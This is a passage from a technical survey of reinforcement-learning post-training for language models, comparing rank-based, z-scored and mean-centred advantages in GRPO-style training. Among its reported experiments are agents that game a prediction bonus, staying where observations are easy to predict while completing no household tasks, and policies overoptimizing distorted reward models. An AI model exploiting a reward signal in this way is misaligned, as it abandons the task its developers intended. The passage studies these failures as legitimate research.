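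| Rule | Objective | Weight at $p=0.05$ | Weight at $p=0.5$ | Weight at $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ties count one half | $p/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ties count as wins | $p^2/2$ | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Ties count as losses | $\tfrac12\big(1-(1-p)^2\big)$ | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Ranks, then z-scored | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 4.59 | 2 | 4.59 |

Counting ties as wins maximizes half the chance that two independent attempts both succeed. This rewards reliability, and a prompt the policy solves 95% of the time gets 19 times the weight of one it solves 5% of the time. Counting ties as losses maximizes half the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds. The chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is called Pass@K, and developers often report it for mathematics and programming, where a user can draw $K$ solutions and keep one that works. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that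 the weight for Pass@K is $K(1-p)^{K-1}$. For $K=2$ this is $2(1-p)$, twice the weight from counting ties as losses. A developer could therefore end up training for Pass@2 just by choosing how a sorting function handles equal scores.

These differences are smaller in small groups if the trainer subtracts the group's average rank. In a group of eight, the weight when ties count as wins is $(1+6p)/8$, which rises from 0.16 at $p=0.05$ to 0.84 at $p=0.95$. In a group of two, all three tie rules give the same advantages. The half-win rule gives a weight of one half at every group size, because the average rank is always one half.

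If GOPO's sorting function breaks ties at random, each correct answer gets the same average rank as under the half-win rule, so the objective is still proportional to $p$, but the noise is greater. Pronesti and colleagues give the mean square of the rank advantages as 1.71 for a group of eight with no ties. Random tie-breaking leaves it at that value, because only shared ranks can lower it.

When tied answers share a rank, rank normalization gives less extra weight to a lone correct answer than z-scoring does. If four of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 0.94 from z-scoring and 1.14 from ranks on GOPO's scale. If only one is right, it gets 2.47 from z-scoring and 2 from ranks.

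### From weights to updates

A prompt with a large weight can still produce a small update if its success rate $p$ is near 0 or 1, where $p$ responds little to changes in the policy's parameters. Suppose each prompt has its own parameter, the log-odds of success. A small step in that parameter changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times the step, so the gradient is the weight times $p(1-p)$. For GRPO, this is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The gradient for a prompt with a 5% success rate is 44% as large as for one with a 50% success rate under GRPO, and 19% as large under the half-win rule. The gradient is largest for prompts solved a third of the time if ties count as losses, and two thirds of the time if they count as wins.

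Bay and Yearick found an exact version of this for a single group. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the group's standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

and the GRPO update equals $\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$, where $\bar s_+$ is the average gradient of log-probability over the right answers and $\bar s_-$ is the average over the wrong ones. They call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The number that GRPO divides by is also the strength of the update that results. Mean-centring without the division gives $\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$, which falls off faster as a group approaches unanimity.

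Bay and Yearick suggest extending the accounting to rank-based advantages. With GOPO's scale and ties counted as one half, the strength is $2\sigma^2G/(G-1)$. For a group of eight, this is the mean-centred update multiplied by about 2.3.

The Big-Math dataset contains 215,608 mathematics problems, each with a solve rate measured over 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. Under mean-centring, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time supply an estimated 13.9% of the total push. Dividing by the standard deviation raises their share to 24.7% and lowers the share of problems solved 40% to 60% of the time from 22.8% to 17.5%. These estimates assume very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share of the easiest and hardest problems rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

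The shift is so much smaller because the answers in a group of eight are often all right or all wrong. For a group of $G$ answers, this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, which on Big-Math averages 44% for groups of eight and 17% for groups of 64. Llama either never solved or always solved 11.2% of the problems, so larger groups would not help on those. The policy learns nothing from groups like these, and ranking their answers without a tie rule would add noise.

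Bay and Yearick's simulation gave each of 6,000 prompts its own success parameter and trained for 150 steps. GRPO raised the average solve rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, compared with 0.88 without dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$. Part of this gap may come from step size, because updates scale with $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$ without the division, and $\sigma^2$ is at most half as large as $\sigma$ since $\sigma$ never exceeds one half. Redrawing groups with identical rewards until they contained both successes and failures worked fastest but required 3.5 times as many samples.

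Small groups may also make a success look more or less surprising than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the mean-centred advantage with what it would be if the trainer knew $p$ exactly. Among groups that are not silent, right answers to hard prompts get too small an advantage, and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. The error persists after dividing by the standard deviation.

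For a prompt with a 5% success rate and a group of eight, a right answer should get an advantage of 0.95 but gets 0.83 on average. Almost all of that shortfall comes from the factor $(G-1)/G$, here seven eighths. Mean-centring applies this factor to every prompt, and a higher learning rate would undo it. Wrong answers get −0.145 instead of −0.05 in mixed groups, which makes up for the 0 they get in groups with no right answer. Averaged over all groups, the update has the right proportions, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bias is conditional.

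The conditional bias matters if a trainer keeps resampling the same prompt until its group is mixed. This resampling triples the weight of the 5% prompt but barely changes the weight of a 50% prompt. Yang and colleagues' remedy gives hard prompts more weight and improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. The improvement supports favouring hard prompts, but it may come as much from the changed objective as from correcting the bias.

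Using a small group changes the update more when rewards are divided by the standard deviation. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, a group of eight produces only 54% of the large-group update, which reduces the prompt's weight from 4.6 to about 2.5. A prompt with a 50% success rate has a weight of 1.9 at the same group size. GRPO at ordinary group sizes therefore weights the hard prompt about 1.3 times as heavily as the 50% prompt, while the arcsine formula gives a ratio of 2.3.

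### Scores that never tie

A reward model gives nearly every response a different score, so GOPO assigns the same set of advantages on every prompt. For a group of eight, their absolute values add up to 9.14. Z-scoring also fixes the overall size of the advantages, since their squares add up to $G-1$ for a group of $G$ responses.

Two prompts might each have eight evenly spaced scores, with a gap between best and worst of 0.01 on one prompt and 3 on the other.

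| Difference between best and worst | Predicted preference for the best over the worst | Best response, mean-centred | Best response, z-score | Best response, GOPO |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 50.25% | +0.005 | +1.43 | +2 |
| 3 | 95.3% | +1.5 | +1.43 | +2 |

Mean-centring gives the second prompt 300 times the influence of the first. The other two methods give both prompts equal influence, even though the reward model predicts that people could hardly tell the first prompt's responses apart.

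Choi and colleagues regard this as a benefit because GOPO amplifies "even small but reliable ordinal differences", whereas some methods pick out prompts whose rewards vary a lot. But the order in a near-tied group may be mostly noise, so how often such small differences are reliable has to be measured.

Ranking treats prompts very differently depending on whether scores tie, and a tiny secondary score can break the ties. If a developer adds a penalty of 0.001 per hundred words to a right-or-wrong reward, the advantages in a group of eight wrong answers are no longer all zero, but range from −2 to +2 based entirely on length. Mean-centring would keep those advantages at around 0.001.

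G3PO, a method from Pronesti and colleagues, ranks answers by correctness and breaks ties with a process reward model, which scores the reasoning steps. Right answers still outrank wrong ones by one half on average, so the weight on correctness is the same as before. But if the success rate is $p$, two answers are tied on correctness with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The process score therefore decides half of all comparisons at a 50% success rate and about 90% at a 5% success rate. On hard prompts, G3PO mostly teaches the policy to prefer the failed attempts that the process model scores higher.

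### When prompts disagree

Equal influence matters most when prompts push the same parameter in opposite directions. Suppose a model adds a worked example to its answers with the same probability $\phi$ on two prompts. The example raises the score by 3 on the first prompt, which is about long division, and lowers it by 0.1 on the second, which asks for a date. Nothing else affects the scores.

Under mean-centring, the push on the habit is proportional to the sum of the score differences:

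$$3-0.1=2.9$$

The model learns to add examples, which raises the average score. With ranks, an answer with the example outranks one without it by one half on the first prompt and trails by one half on the second:

$$\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0$$

If a habit raises the score by more than 0.2 on one prompt and lowers it by 0.1 on another, the two effects can cancel under rank normalization, and the model learns nothing about the habit. Z-scores cancel in the same way. If the habit also lowers the score by 0.1 on a third prompt, rank normalization trains the model to drop it, even though dropping it would lower the average score. This happens because ranks reflect how many prompts benefit, regardless of how much each one gains or loses.

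The cancellation is complete only because nothing else affects the scores. Suppose that other features of the answers also move the scores, with a standard deviation of 1 on both prompts. An answer with the example then outscores one without it in 98.3% of comparisons on the first prompt and 47.2% on the second. The rank margins are +0.483 and −0.028, so training on ranks also favors the habit overall. The weight of an effect depends on its size relative to the variation in scores on its own prompt. Prompts where all the answers are nearly the same therefore have an outsized influence, because even a slight effect largely determines the ranking there.

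The Borda count, a voting method, uses the same arithmetic. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons orders responses by Borda count when the data doesn't identify who made each judgement. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. A minority needs the information badly. Mentioning the grant has the higher average benefit but loses most comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

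They write the Borda count of an option $a$ as

$$\text{BC}(a)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big]$$

where $u(a,z)$ is the option's value in context $z$ and $F_z$ converts that value into its percentile among all the options in that context. Averaging $u(a,z)$ directly would give the expected value. Rank normalization makes the same conversion with prompts in place of voters. It replaces each score with a percentile on its prompt, and the shared parameters then average the percentiles.

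The comparison is imperfect because a language model's input includes the prompt, whereas a reward model's input doesn't include who is judging. With enough training, the language model can learn to add examples when answering arithmetic questions but not questions about dates, which removes the conflict. Ranking also compares a response with others from the current policy, whereas the Borda count here uses a fixed set of options. The worry therefore applies to habits that a model carries across prompts, especially early in training. It adds to the original worry, because the reward model's scores may already be Borda counts over annotators before a trainer ranks them.

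The Borda count underweights extreme values, which hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the Borda count ranks options in the same order as expected value if the hidden variation is the same for every option and reasonably well behaved.

Probability forecasts show the problem in a more realistic setting. Suppose a model answers many similar questions about events that happen 70% of the time. The Brier score penalizes a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, and honest forecasts minimize the average penalty. Compared with an honest forecast of 70%, a forecast of 100% has a penalty 0.09 lower when the event happens and 0.51 higher when it doesn't, so its average penalty is 0.09 higher. But the 100% forecast has the lower penalty on 70% of questions, so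 training on ranks would teach the model to claim certainty.

With two forecasts per question, z-scoring gives the same advantages as ranking, so it should also produce overconfidence. *AlphaBet* (2026) tested dividing by the group's standard deviation in larger forecasting runs, training GLM-4.5-Air on the Brier score and, separately, on a logarithmic score. In both cases, the division made the probabilities steadily worse on both scores, mainly by making them too extreme. The accuracy of the model's top choice hardly changed. The division mainly harmed calibration, as would be expected from weighting every question equally.

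### Whether prompts should count equally

Giving prompts equal influence makes the most sense when the spread of their scores is a poor measure of how much the differences between responses matter. A reward model may spread its scores more widely for code than for poetry, even if people don't care more about code. Mean-centring alone would then let code dominate the updates to the shared parameters. Equal influence also prevents a few prompts with extreme scores from determining the update for a whole batch.

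*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) also gives an optimization argument for dividing by each prompt's standard deviation. It treats the division as an adaptive step size and proves, under certain assumptions, that this can converge faster than mean-centring. The benefit should be largest while the prompts that still provide a signal differ a lot, and small once only a few similar ones remain. This argument is about the speed of learning, so it doesn't show that giving prompts equal influence leads to better compromises between them.

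Giving every prompt equal influence has a drawback, because a narrow spread of rewards often means there is little to learn. If eight summaries are equally good, ranking them teaches the policy little, and each such prompt takes influence away from one where the policy makes serious mistakes. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups, one scored 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, that end up with similar advantages after the division. Ranks would make their advantages identical. In the paper's experiments, the model improved faster and reached a higher peak when training subtracted the mean and multiplied by a fixed factor of 6 instead of dividing.

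For right-or-wrong rewards, Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other objective to $p$. If a model can learn to solve every prompt, every increasing function of $p$ leads to the same result. The choice matters when a model must trade some prompts off against others, but they consider its practical effects hard to predict. They also show how to build advantages for almost any objective $h(p)$, by setting the gap between right and wrong answers to $h'(s/(G-1))$ when $s$ of the other $G-1$ answers are right. A developer who wants to favour hard prompts can therefore do so directly, without relying on a side effect of a tie rule or a division.

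### Tests of dividing by the spread

Most experiments have tested z-scoring, which, like ranking, gives prompts equal influence when scores are continuous. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing. All three performed about equally well, and the paper's recipe uses the batch-wide version. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, dividing by the standard deviation lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's final accuracy from 85% to 60%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 84% without the division and 86% with it.

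*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) compares four variants of GRPO that differ in how they normalize response lengths and advantages. Hou used each to train a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt. After 80 steps, the variants' average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. The variant without length normalization or division by the standard deviation scored 52.9% and 54.4%, slightly above the standard run's 52.6%. That difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

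In Hou's experiments, groups whose answers were all right or all wrong mattered far more than the weighting, which can't make up for a lack of mixed groups. Without worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model solved 0.08% of the problems, so 99.4% of groups would have been all wrong. With three worked examples, it solved 18.3%, and about 80% of groups contained both right and wrong answers.

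The division can have severe effects when rewards include a small secondary score. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agents earned 10 points for completing a task. They also predicted what they would observe next and earned a bonus whenever their predictions improved from one step to the next. The bonus could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1 points.

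Dividing by the standard deviation let the bonus dominate training. When every attempt in a group failed, the only remaining differences in reward came from the bonus and a small penalty for invalid actions, and the division made these as large as the differences in other groups. The agents learned to stay where observations were easy to predict. They then failed more often, which further increased the bonus's influence. The 4-billion-parameter agent ended up predicting perfectly but completing no tasks. Runs with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters ended the same way.

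Wang tried bonus coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and the agent collapsed each time, because the division cancels the coefficient when the bonus accounts for most of the spread. Removing only the division raised success from zero to 51.6%. An agent trained with the division but no bonus reached 49.5%, and one trained with neither reached 52.6%, so the bonus did not improve success even without the division. Keeping the division but skipping the groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6%.

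Random noise with the same variance as the bonus lowered success to 23.4% but did not cause a collapse. Amplified noise slows learning, but the collapse also required a signal the agent could exploit.

Neither Hou nor Wang tested ranks. Ranking would also have discarded the size of Wang's bonus, since the most predictable of several failed attempts would get +2 however small its lead. But GOPO's advantages stay between -2 and +2, while Wang measured values of 5 to 9, which arose because the trainer z-scored all the steps of a group's attempts together. It is unknown whether GOPO's limit would prevent the collapse or only delay it.

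## How the spacing of ranks affects risk and diversity

Replacing scores with ranks requires choosing *rank weights*, the function that turns each rank into a reward. GOPO spaces these rewards evenly, so moving from eighth place to seventh raises the reward as much as moving from second to first. Other spacings put most of the reward near the top or the bottom, which changes how much risk the policy takes and how varied its responses remain.

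### One group of eight under four sets of weights

The table gives the advantages of eight responses with no ties. Each column has a mean of zero and a mean square of 1, so the columns differ only in shape. The weights are the group rank $u$, its square $u^2$, the logarithm of the rank, and a cut-off that rewards the best two responses equally. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the logarithmic column uses the share of the group that a response beats or equals, including itself.

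| Place | Even | Squared | Logarithmic | Best two only |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | +1.53 | +1.89 | +1.15 | +1.73 |
| 2 | +1.09 | +1.11 | +0.94 | +1.73 |
| 3 | +0.65 | +0.45 | +0.71 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.22 | −0.09 | +0.43 | −0.58 |
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.51 | +0.09 | −0.58 |
| 6 | −0.65 | −0.81 | −0.34 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −1.09 | −0.99 | −0.96 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −1.53 | −1.05 | −2.01 | −0.58 |

Squared ranks separate the best response from the second by 0.78 and the two worst by only 0.06. The logarithm separates the top two by 0.20 and the bottom two by 1.05, so the policy mainly learns to avoid its worst responses. The fourth-best response becomes more likely under even and logarithmic weights and less likely under the other two.

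### The incentive to widen or narrow

Suppose that the current policy's rewards on a prompt are normally distributed, and let $z$ be a reward's distance from the mean in standard deviations. In a very large group its rank is $\Phi(z)$. Now keep the comparison set frozen, as IGO does, and widen the new policy's distribution slightly, so that $z$ becomes $ze^{\varepsilon}$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the change in the logarithm of the standard deviation. For rank weights $w$, the expected reward changes at the rate

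$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(\Phi(ze^{\varepsilon}))\big]\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=\mathbb{E}\big[z\,\varphi(z)\,w'(\Phi(z))\big]$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. With even weights $w'=1$, and the positive and negative values of $z\varphi(z)$ cancel. The policy gains nothing from widening and loses nothing either. With squared ranks $w'=2\Phi(z)$, and integration by parts gives

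$$2\int z\,\varphi(z)^2\,\Phi(z)\,dz=\frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt3}\approx0.092$$

A response's rank $u$ is its chance of beating one random rival, and $u^2$ is its chance of beating both of two random rivals. Widening the distribution produces more very good and more very bad responses. The extra wins and losses against one rival balance, but the average chance of beating two rises, because a mediocre response rarely beats two rivals and making it worse lowers that chance only slightly.

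To first order, raising the mean increases expected reward by 0.282 per standard deviation under both even and squared weights. Under squared weights, making the distribution 10% wider increases expected reward as much as raising the mean by 0.03 standard deviations. The same widening is equivalent to raising the mean by 0.06 standard deviations if only the top quarter earns a reward, and by 0.12 if only the top tenth does. Under logarithmic weights, it is equivalent to lowering the mean by 0.06 standard deviations.

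Squaring the ranks has less effect in small groups. If a response beats a share $q$ of what the policy produces, its squared rank in a group of $G$ averages $q^2+q(1-q)/(G-1)$. For a group of eight, this is $\frac{6}{7}q^2+\frac{1}{7}q$, which lowers the incentive from 0.092 to 0.079. In a group of two, the only ranks are 0 and 1, so squaring them changes nothing.

The choice of weights can decide whether a policy gambles. In the earlier choice between a sure 1 and a 40% chance of 10, evenly spaced ranks moved the policy entirely to the safe approach. If the policy plays safe with probability $p$ and the trainer squares the ranks, the safe approach leads in a large group by

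$$0.05-0.14p-0.06p^2$$

The lead is positive when $p$ is small and negative when $p$ is large, so training settles at $p\approx0.31$. The policy then averages 3.06, compared with 1 for always playing safe and 4 for always gambling.

Top-heavy weights favor rare excellent responses less than their name suggests, because they depend only on a response's rank, not on how much better it is than the others. The best of eight responses gets +1.89 whether it is a breakthrough or barely better than the second. When breakthroughs are as rare as the 1% jackpots described earlier, most groups contain none, and an ordinary response gets the +1.89. Rewarding only the top 1% of responses would single out the breakthroughs, but estimating that cut-off takes hundreds of samples per prompt.

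A wide spread of scores doesn't imply a variety of responses. A policy could write a hundred different proofs that all score 1, or alternate between two memorized answers that score 0 and 10. Diversity also depends on how the trainer updates the policy. Ollivier and colleagues argue that following the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes, loses as little diversity as possible for the progress made.

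### One draw or several

With reference ranks, the best weights depend on how many responses users will draw from the trained model. A trainer with KL penalty strength $\beta$ and weights $w$ on the reference rank $q$ aims at the policy

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(q(y))/\beta}$$

If $w$ is the logarithm, the exponential becomes $q^{1/\beta}$. *InfAlign* shows that drawing $N$ responses from the reference model and keeping the best gives the distribution $N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y)^{N-1}$. The policy matches this distribution when $\beta=1/(N-1)$, so $\beta=1/3$ reproduces the best of four. Training a model to sample from this distribution in a single draw is called best-of-$N$ distillation.

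Taking the best of four draws raises the average reward but makes rewards less varied. If rewards are normally distributed, the mean rises by 1.03 standard deviations and the standard deviation falls to 0.70 of its original value. This narrowing is consistent with logarithmic weights, which penalize a wider spread. Evenly spaced reference ranks favor neither a wider nor a narrower spread at first, but they favor a narrower one as the policy improves. Once the policy's mean is one standard deviation above the reference model's, the policy wins 76% of comparisons if its spread is unchanged and 81% if its spread is halved.

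A narrow distribution is a drawback if users draw several responses from the *trained* model and keep the best one. *InfAlign* derives the weights that maximize the win rate when both models get $N$ tries. Their slope at rank $q$ is proportional to $F(q)^{N-1}q^{N-1}$, where $F(q)$ is the share of the trained policy's responses at or below that rank. The slope is zero at the bottom and steepest at the top. With four tries, even and logarithmic weights both fall short of this optimum, while the simpler function $e^{10q}$ nearly reaches it. About 63% of the rise in $e^{10q}$ occurs between ranks 0.9 and 1.

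The paper tested these weights on PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, with 100 reference responses per prompt. Compared with the best competing method, $e^{10q}$ raised the best-of-four win rate by up to 3% on helpful dialogue and 8% on summaries. The weight $-e^{-10q}$ suits a developer worried that an attacker will retry a prompt until the model gives a harmful response. It raised the win rate by up to 5% when the two models' worst responses were compared.

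### Weights on sorted scores

Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, also apply weights to ranks but keep the scores. Their objective draws $k$ responses, sorts the rewards from $R_{(1)}$, the lowest, to $R_{(k)}$, the highest, and takes a weighted sum:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_jR_{(j)}\Big]$$

Equal weights give the ordinary mean. Putting all the weight on the highest term gives the expected best of $k$, and putting it on the lowest terms gives the average of the worst cases. Putting it on the middle terms gives a median or a trimmed mean, both of which ignore outliers.

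OrderGrad estimates the gradient from a group of $N>k$ responses by computing the weighted sum for every subset of $k$. A response's advantage is the average over subsets that include it minus the average over subsets that leave it out. The estimate is unbiased because the second average doesn't depend on the response. With precomputed weights, the calculation takes about a millisecond for 10,000 samples.

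In the earlier group of five, with rewards 3.0, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 and −1.0, the advantages for the best of two are +2.97, −0.66, −0.74, −0.78 and −0.78. The two worst responses get the same value because −0.1 is the higher score only in its pair with −1.0, and that pair counts towards both. Unlike ranks, these advantages depend on the size of the scores, so if a faulty reward model raised the top score from 3.0 to 30, that response's advantage would rise to 29.97. OrderGrad therefore lets the trainer control risk but does not protect against inflated scores as ranks do, unless the trainer feeds it ranks instead of scores or chooses weights that drop the extremes.

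In their main experiments, Parmas and colleagues trained two models on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards and eight responses per prompt. They compared three methods: GRPO, training for the best of four responses, and training for "Top2@4", the average of the two highest rewards out of four. The table gives the average share of problems solved on five benchmarks, with one try and with 256.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, 1 try | Qwen3-4B, 256 tries | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 1 try | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 256 tries |
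|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 31.0% | 76.4% | 22.4% | 77.2% |
| GRPO | 41.1% | 71.9% | 42.3% | 77.6% |
| Best of four | 35.9% | 78.5% | 38.8% | 80.2% |
| Top2@4 | 41.5% | 81.0% | 40.6% | 79.8% |

GRPO improved the smaller model's result on one try but made it worse than the untrained model on 256 tries. Training for the best of four prevented that loss but lowered the one-try result by several points. Top2@4, which averages the best two of four rewards, recovered most or all of those points, possibly because an average of two top rewards is a steadier signal than one. Focusing more narrowly on the top rewards had little further benefit. On the smaller model, averaging the best two of six lowered the one-try result to 37.0% and raised the 256-try result by only 0.2 points.

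All these runs also divided the advantages by the group's standard deviation, a step the proof of unbiasedness doesn't cover. When rewards are only right or wrong, the weights mostly change how much each prompt counts relative to the others. Before the division, Top2@4 gives a prompt with success rate $p$ a weight of $(1-p)^2(2+4p)$, which is 1.99 at 5%, 1 at 50% and 0.01 at 95%. The experiment therefore tests favouring hard prompts as much as it tests favouring the best responses within a prompt.

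The weights can also differ from one reward to another. When GRPO subtracted a length penalty from every response's reward, the larger model's one-try result fell from 42.3% to 15.7%. OrderGrad rewarded correctness in the best two of four responses and penalized length only in the longest two. Its one-try result was 40.3%, and it eliminated the extremely long responses. GRPO's collapse may be partly due to dividing by the standard deviation, as the collapse in Wang's household-task experiments was.

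The weights can instead emphasize the worst outcomes, as in a simulated investment problem where one asset usually paid well but occasionally crashed. A policy trained on the mean put 70% of its money in that asset, returned 14.6% on average and lost money in 35.3% of runs. A policy trained on the worst fifth of outcomes put in only 16%, returned 10.7% on average and lost money in 0.5% of runs.

### The best of several reference ranks

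In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) combine the best-of-$k$ objective with reference ranks. They use *sharpening* to mean training that concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds easily. Sharpening makes the model's first try more likely to succeed, but it can reduce the range of problems the model solves when given many tries.

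Their objective is the expected highest reference rank among $k$ responses, minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. It has an exact solution if scores never tie. Let $G(q)$ be the share of the optimal policy's responses with reference rank at most $q$, and let $g=G'$ be its density. The reference model's own ranks have density 1, so $g(q)$ is the factor by which training multiplies the probability of a response at rank $q$. A response raises the maximum only when it beats the other $k-1$, which happens with probability $G(q)^{k-1}$. The optimal policy therefore satisfies

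$$\frac{g'(q)}{g(q)}=\frac{k}{\beta}\,G(q)^{k-1}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(q)=C+\frac{G(q)^k}{\beta}$$

where the constant $C$ makes $G(1)=1$. The same policy is optimal for ordinary, one-response training if the reward is $\beta\log g(q)$. This reward has slope $kG(q)^{k-1}$. For $k=1$ the slope is 1 everywhere, which gives evenly spaced ranks. For larger $k$ it starts at zero and rises to $k$ at the top.

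Because $C$ and $G$ depend only on $k$ and $\beta$, a trainer can compute the rewards once and then look them up. The method, KAPPO, samples 30 reference responses per prompt before training. It then needs only one new response per prompt at each step, instead of the $k$ or more that earlier methods need.

Instead of ranking right-or-wrong rewards, KAPPO multiplies each prompt's reward by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, where $p^*$ is the optimal policy's success rate. This is the Pass@K weight from the previous section, evaluated at the end of training instead of at the current step. Ranking the rewards or dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel the multiplier, so with GRPO the trainer has to apply it after normalizing.

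On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, KAPPO with $k=4$ raised Qwen3-4B's four-try success rate from 54.3% to 78.6%. PKPO, a method built for this objective, reached 78.7% but used four times as many responses during training. On AIME 2026, a harder competition, ordinary training improved first-try success the most, but training with $k>1$ overtook it as the number of tries grew.

Matrenok and colleagues also tested the rank version on programming, with the share of tests passed as the score. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems and evaluated it on the hard part of LiveCodeBench. As before, evenly spaced ranks usually gave the largest gain on one try, but the untrained model eventually caught up as the number of tries grew, while models trained with $k=2$ or $k=4$ kept more of their lead.

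Top-heavy weights require accurate ranks at the top, where a small sample estimates them worst. With 30 reference responses, $k=4$ and $\beta=0.1$, the standard error of the reward is 2.6% of its full range for a response at the median and 18.3% for one at rank 0.9. A response whose true rank is 0.99 beats all 30 reference responses 74% of the time and then gets the maximum reward. The trainer reuses the same 30 responses throughout training, so these errors do not average out.

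The programming runs used much smaller values of $\beta$, which concentrate even more of the reward's range at the top ranks. At $\beta=0.001$ and $k=4$, one of the settings tried, about two thirds of the range lies between beating 29 reference responses and beating all 30. The reward therefore depends mostly on whether a program matched or beat the best of the 30.

Ties cause a further problem on hard prompts, because the method counts a tie with a reference response as a win. If all 30 reference programs fail every test, a new program that also fails every test ties with all of them and gets the maximum reward. A program that passes every test gets the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor success on the prompt where it would be most informative. Counting a tie as half a win would give the failure a rank of 0.5 and the success a rank of 1.

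## Which reward-model errors ranks remove, leave or amplify

Rank normalization removes every reward-model error that leaves the order of a prompt's responses unchanged. When an error changes the order, ranks limit how much a single badly scored response can gain. But they can amplify an error that swaps two nearly equal responses, because ranks ignore how small the difference in score was.

### Six kinds of error

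| Error | Mean-centring | Z-scoring | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant added to every score on a prompt | Removed, because it cancels with the mean | Removed | Removed |
| Every score on a prompt multiplied by one positive number | The prompt's influence changes by that factor | Removed, because the standard deviation changes by the same factor | Removed |
| Uneven stretching that keeps the order | Changes the advantages | Changes the advantages relative to one another | Removed |
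| One score far too high | That response's advantage grows without limit | Its advantage has a limit, but the others become almost equal | It moves to first place, and each response it passes drops one place |
| Random noise | Keeps its size | Grows on prompts where responses are close in quality | Grows on the same prompts |
| A steady bias, such as favouring length | Keeps its size | Grows on prompts where responses are close in quality | Grows on the same prompts |

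The first three rows are *scale errors*, which distort the size of score differences but keep the order within each prompt. Noise and bias also cause *ordering errors*, which place a worse response above a better one. An outlier causes an ordering error only if the response it puts first isn't the best one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the third kind of error by distorting a reward model's scores. They raised the absolute value of each score to a power, kept its sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the distorted scores. Powers of 6, 8 and 10 preserved the order of the scores but made a few of them extremely large. A stronger reward model that was not used in training then rated the responses. Under the usual KL penalty, its ratings rose at first and then collapsed,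 while the distorted training reward generally kept climbing.

The experiment didn't include ranks, but ranks are the same for every power, so a policy trained on them would receive identical updates from all the distorted versions of the reward. It would still inherit the original reward model's mistakes.

*HumorGen* (2026) reports a milder case with ratings of jokes. A few jokes scored far above the rest, so the median advantage after z-scoring was −0.48. Clipping the top two ratings before z-scoring did not fix the skew, but using ranks moved the median to zero. *HumorGen* also warns that ranks discard how strongly one joke was preferred over another.

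### One score that is far too high

One inflated score, as the group of five showed, leaves the other responses with almost equal z-scores. Subtracting a median instead of the mean doesn't solve this. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that if a method subtracts a stable centre and divides by one common scale, either the outlier's advantage grows without limit or the others become indistinguishable. Their remedy bounds each response's distance $u$ from the centre before dividing:

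$$\chi(u)=\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}}$$

Small distances from the centre hardly change, and no distance can exceed $\kappa$. For the earlier group with rewards 3.0, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 and −1.0, using the median as the centre and $\kappa=1$ gives advantages of 1.78, 0.19, 0, −0.19 and −1.33. Raising the top score from 3.0 to 30 changes them only to 1.81, 0.18, 0, −0.18 and −1.28. Ranks wouldn't change, but they place 0.1 as far above 0.0 as 3.0 is above 0.1. The bounded version protects against the outlier nearly as well and keeps small gaps small within the group.

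With a KL penalty, reference ranks also limit how common an overrated response can become. If the ranks are evenly spaced, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for a response of rank $q$ by

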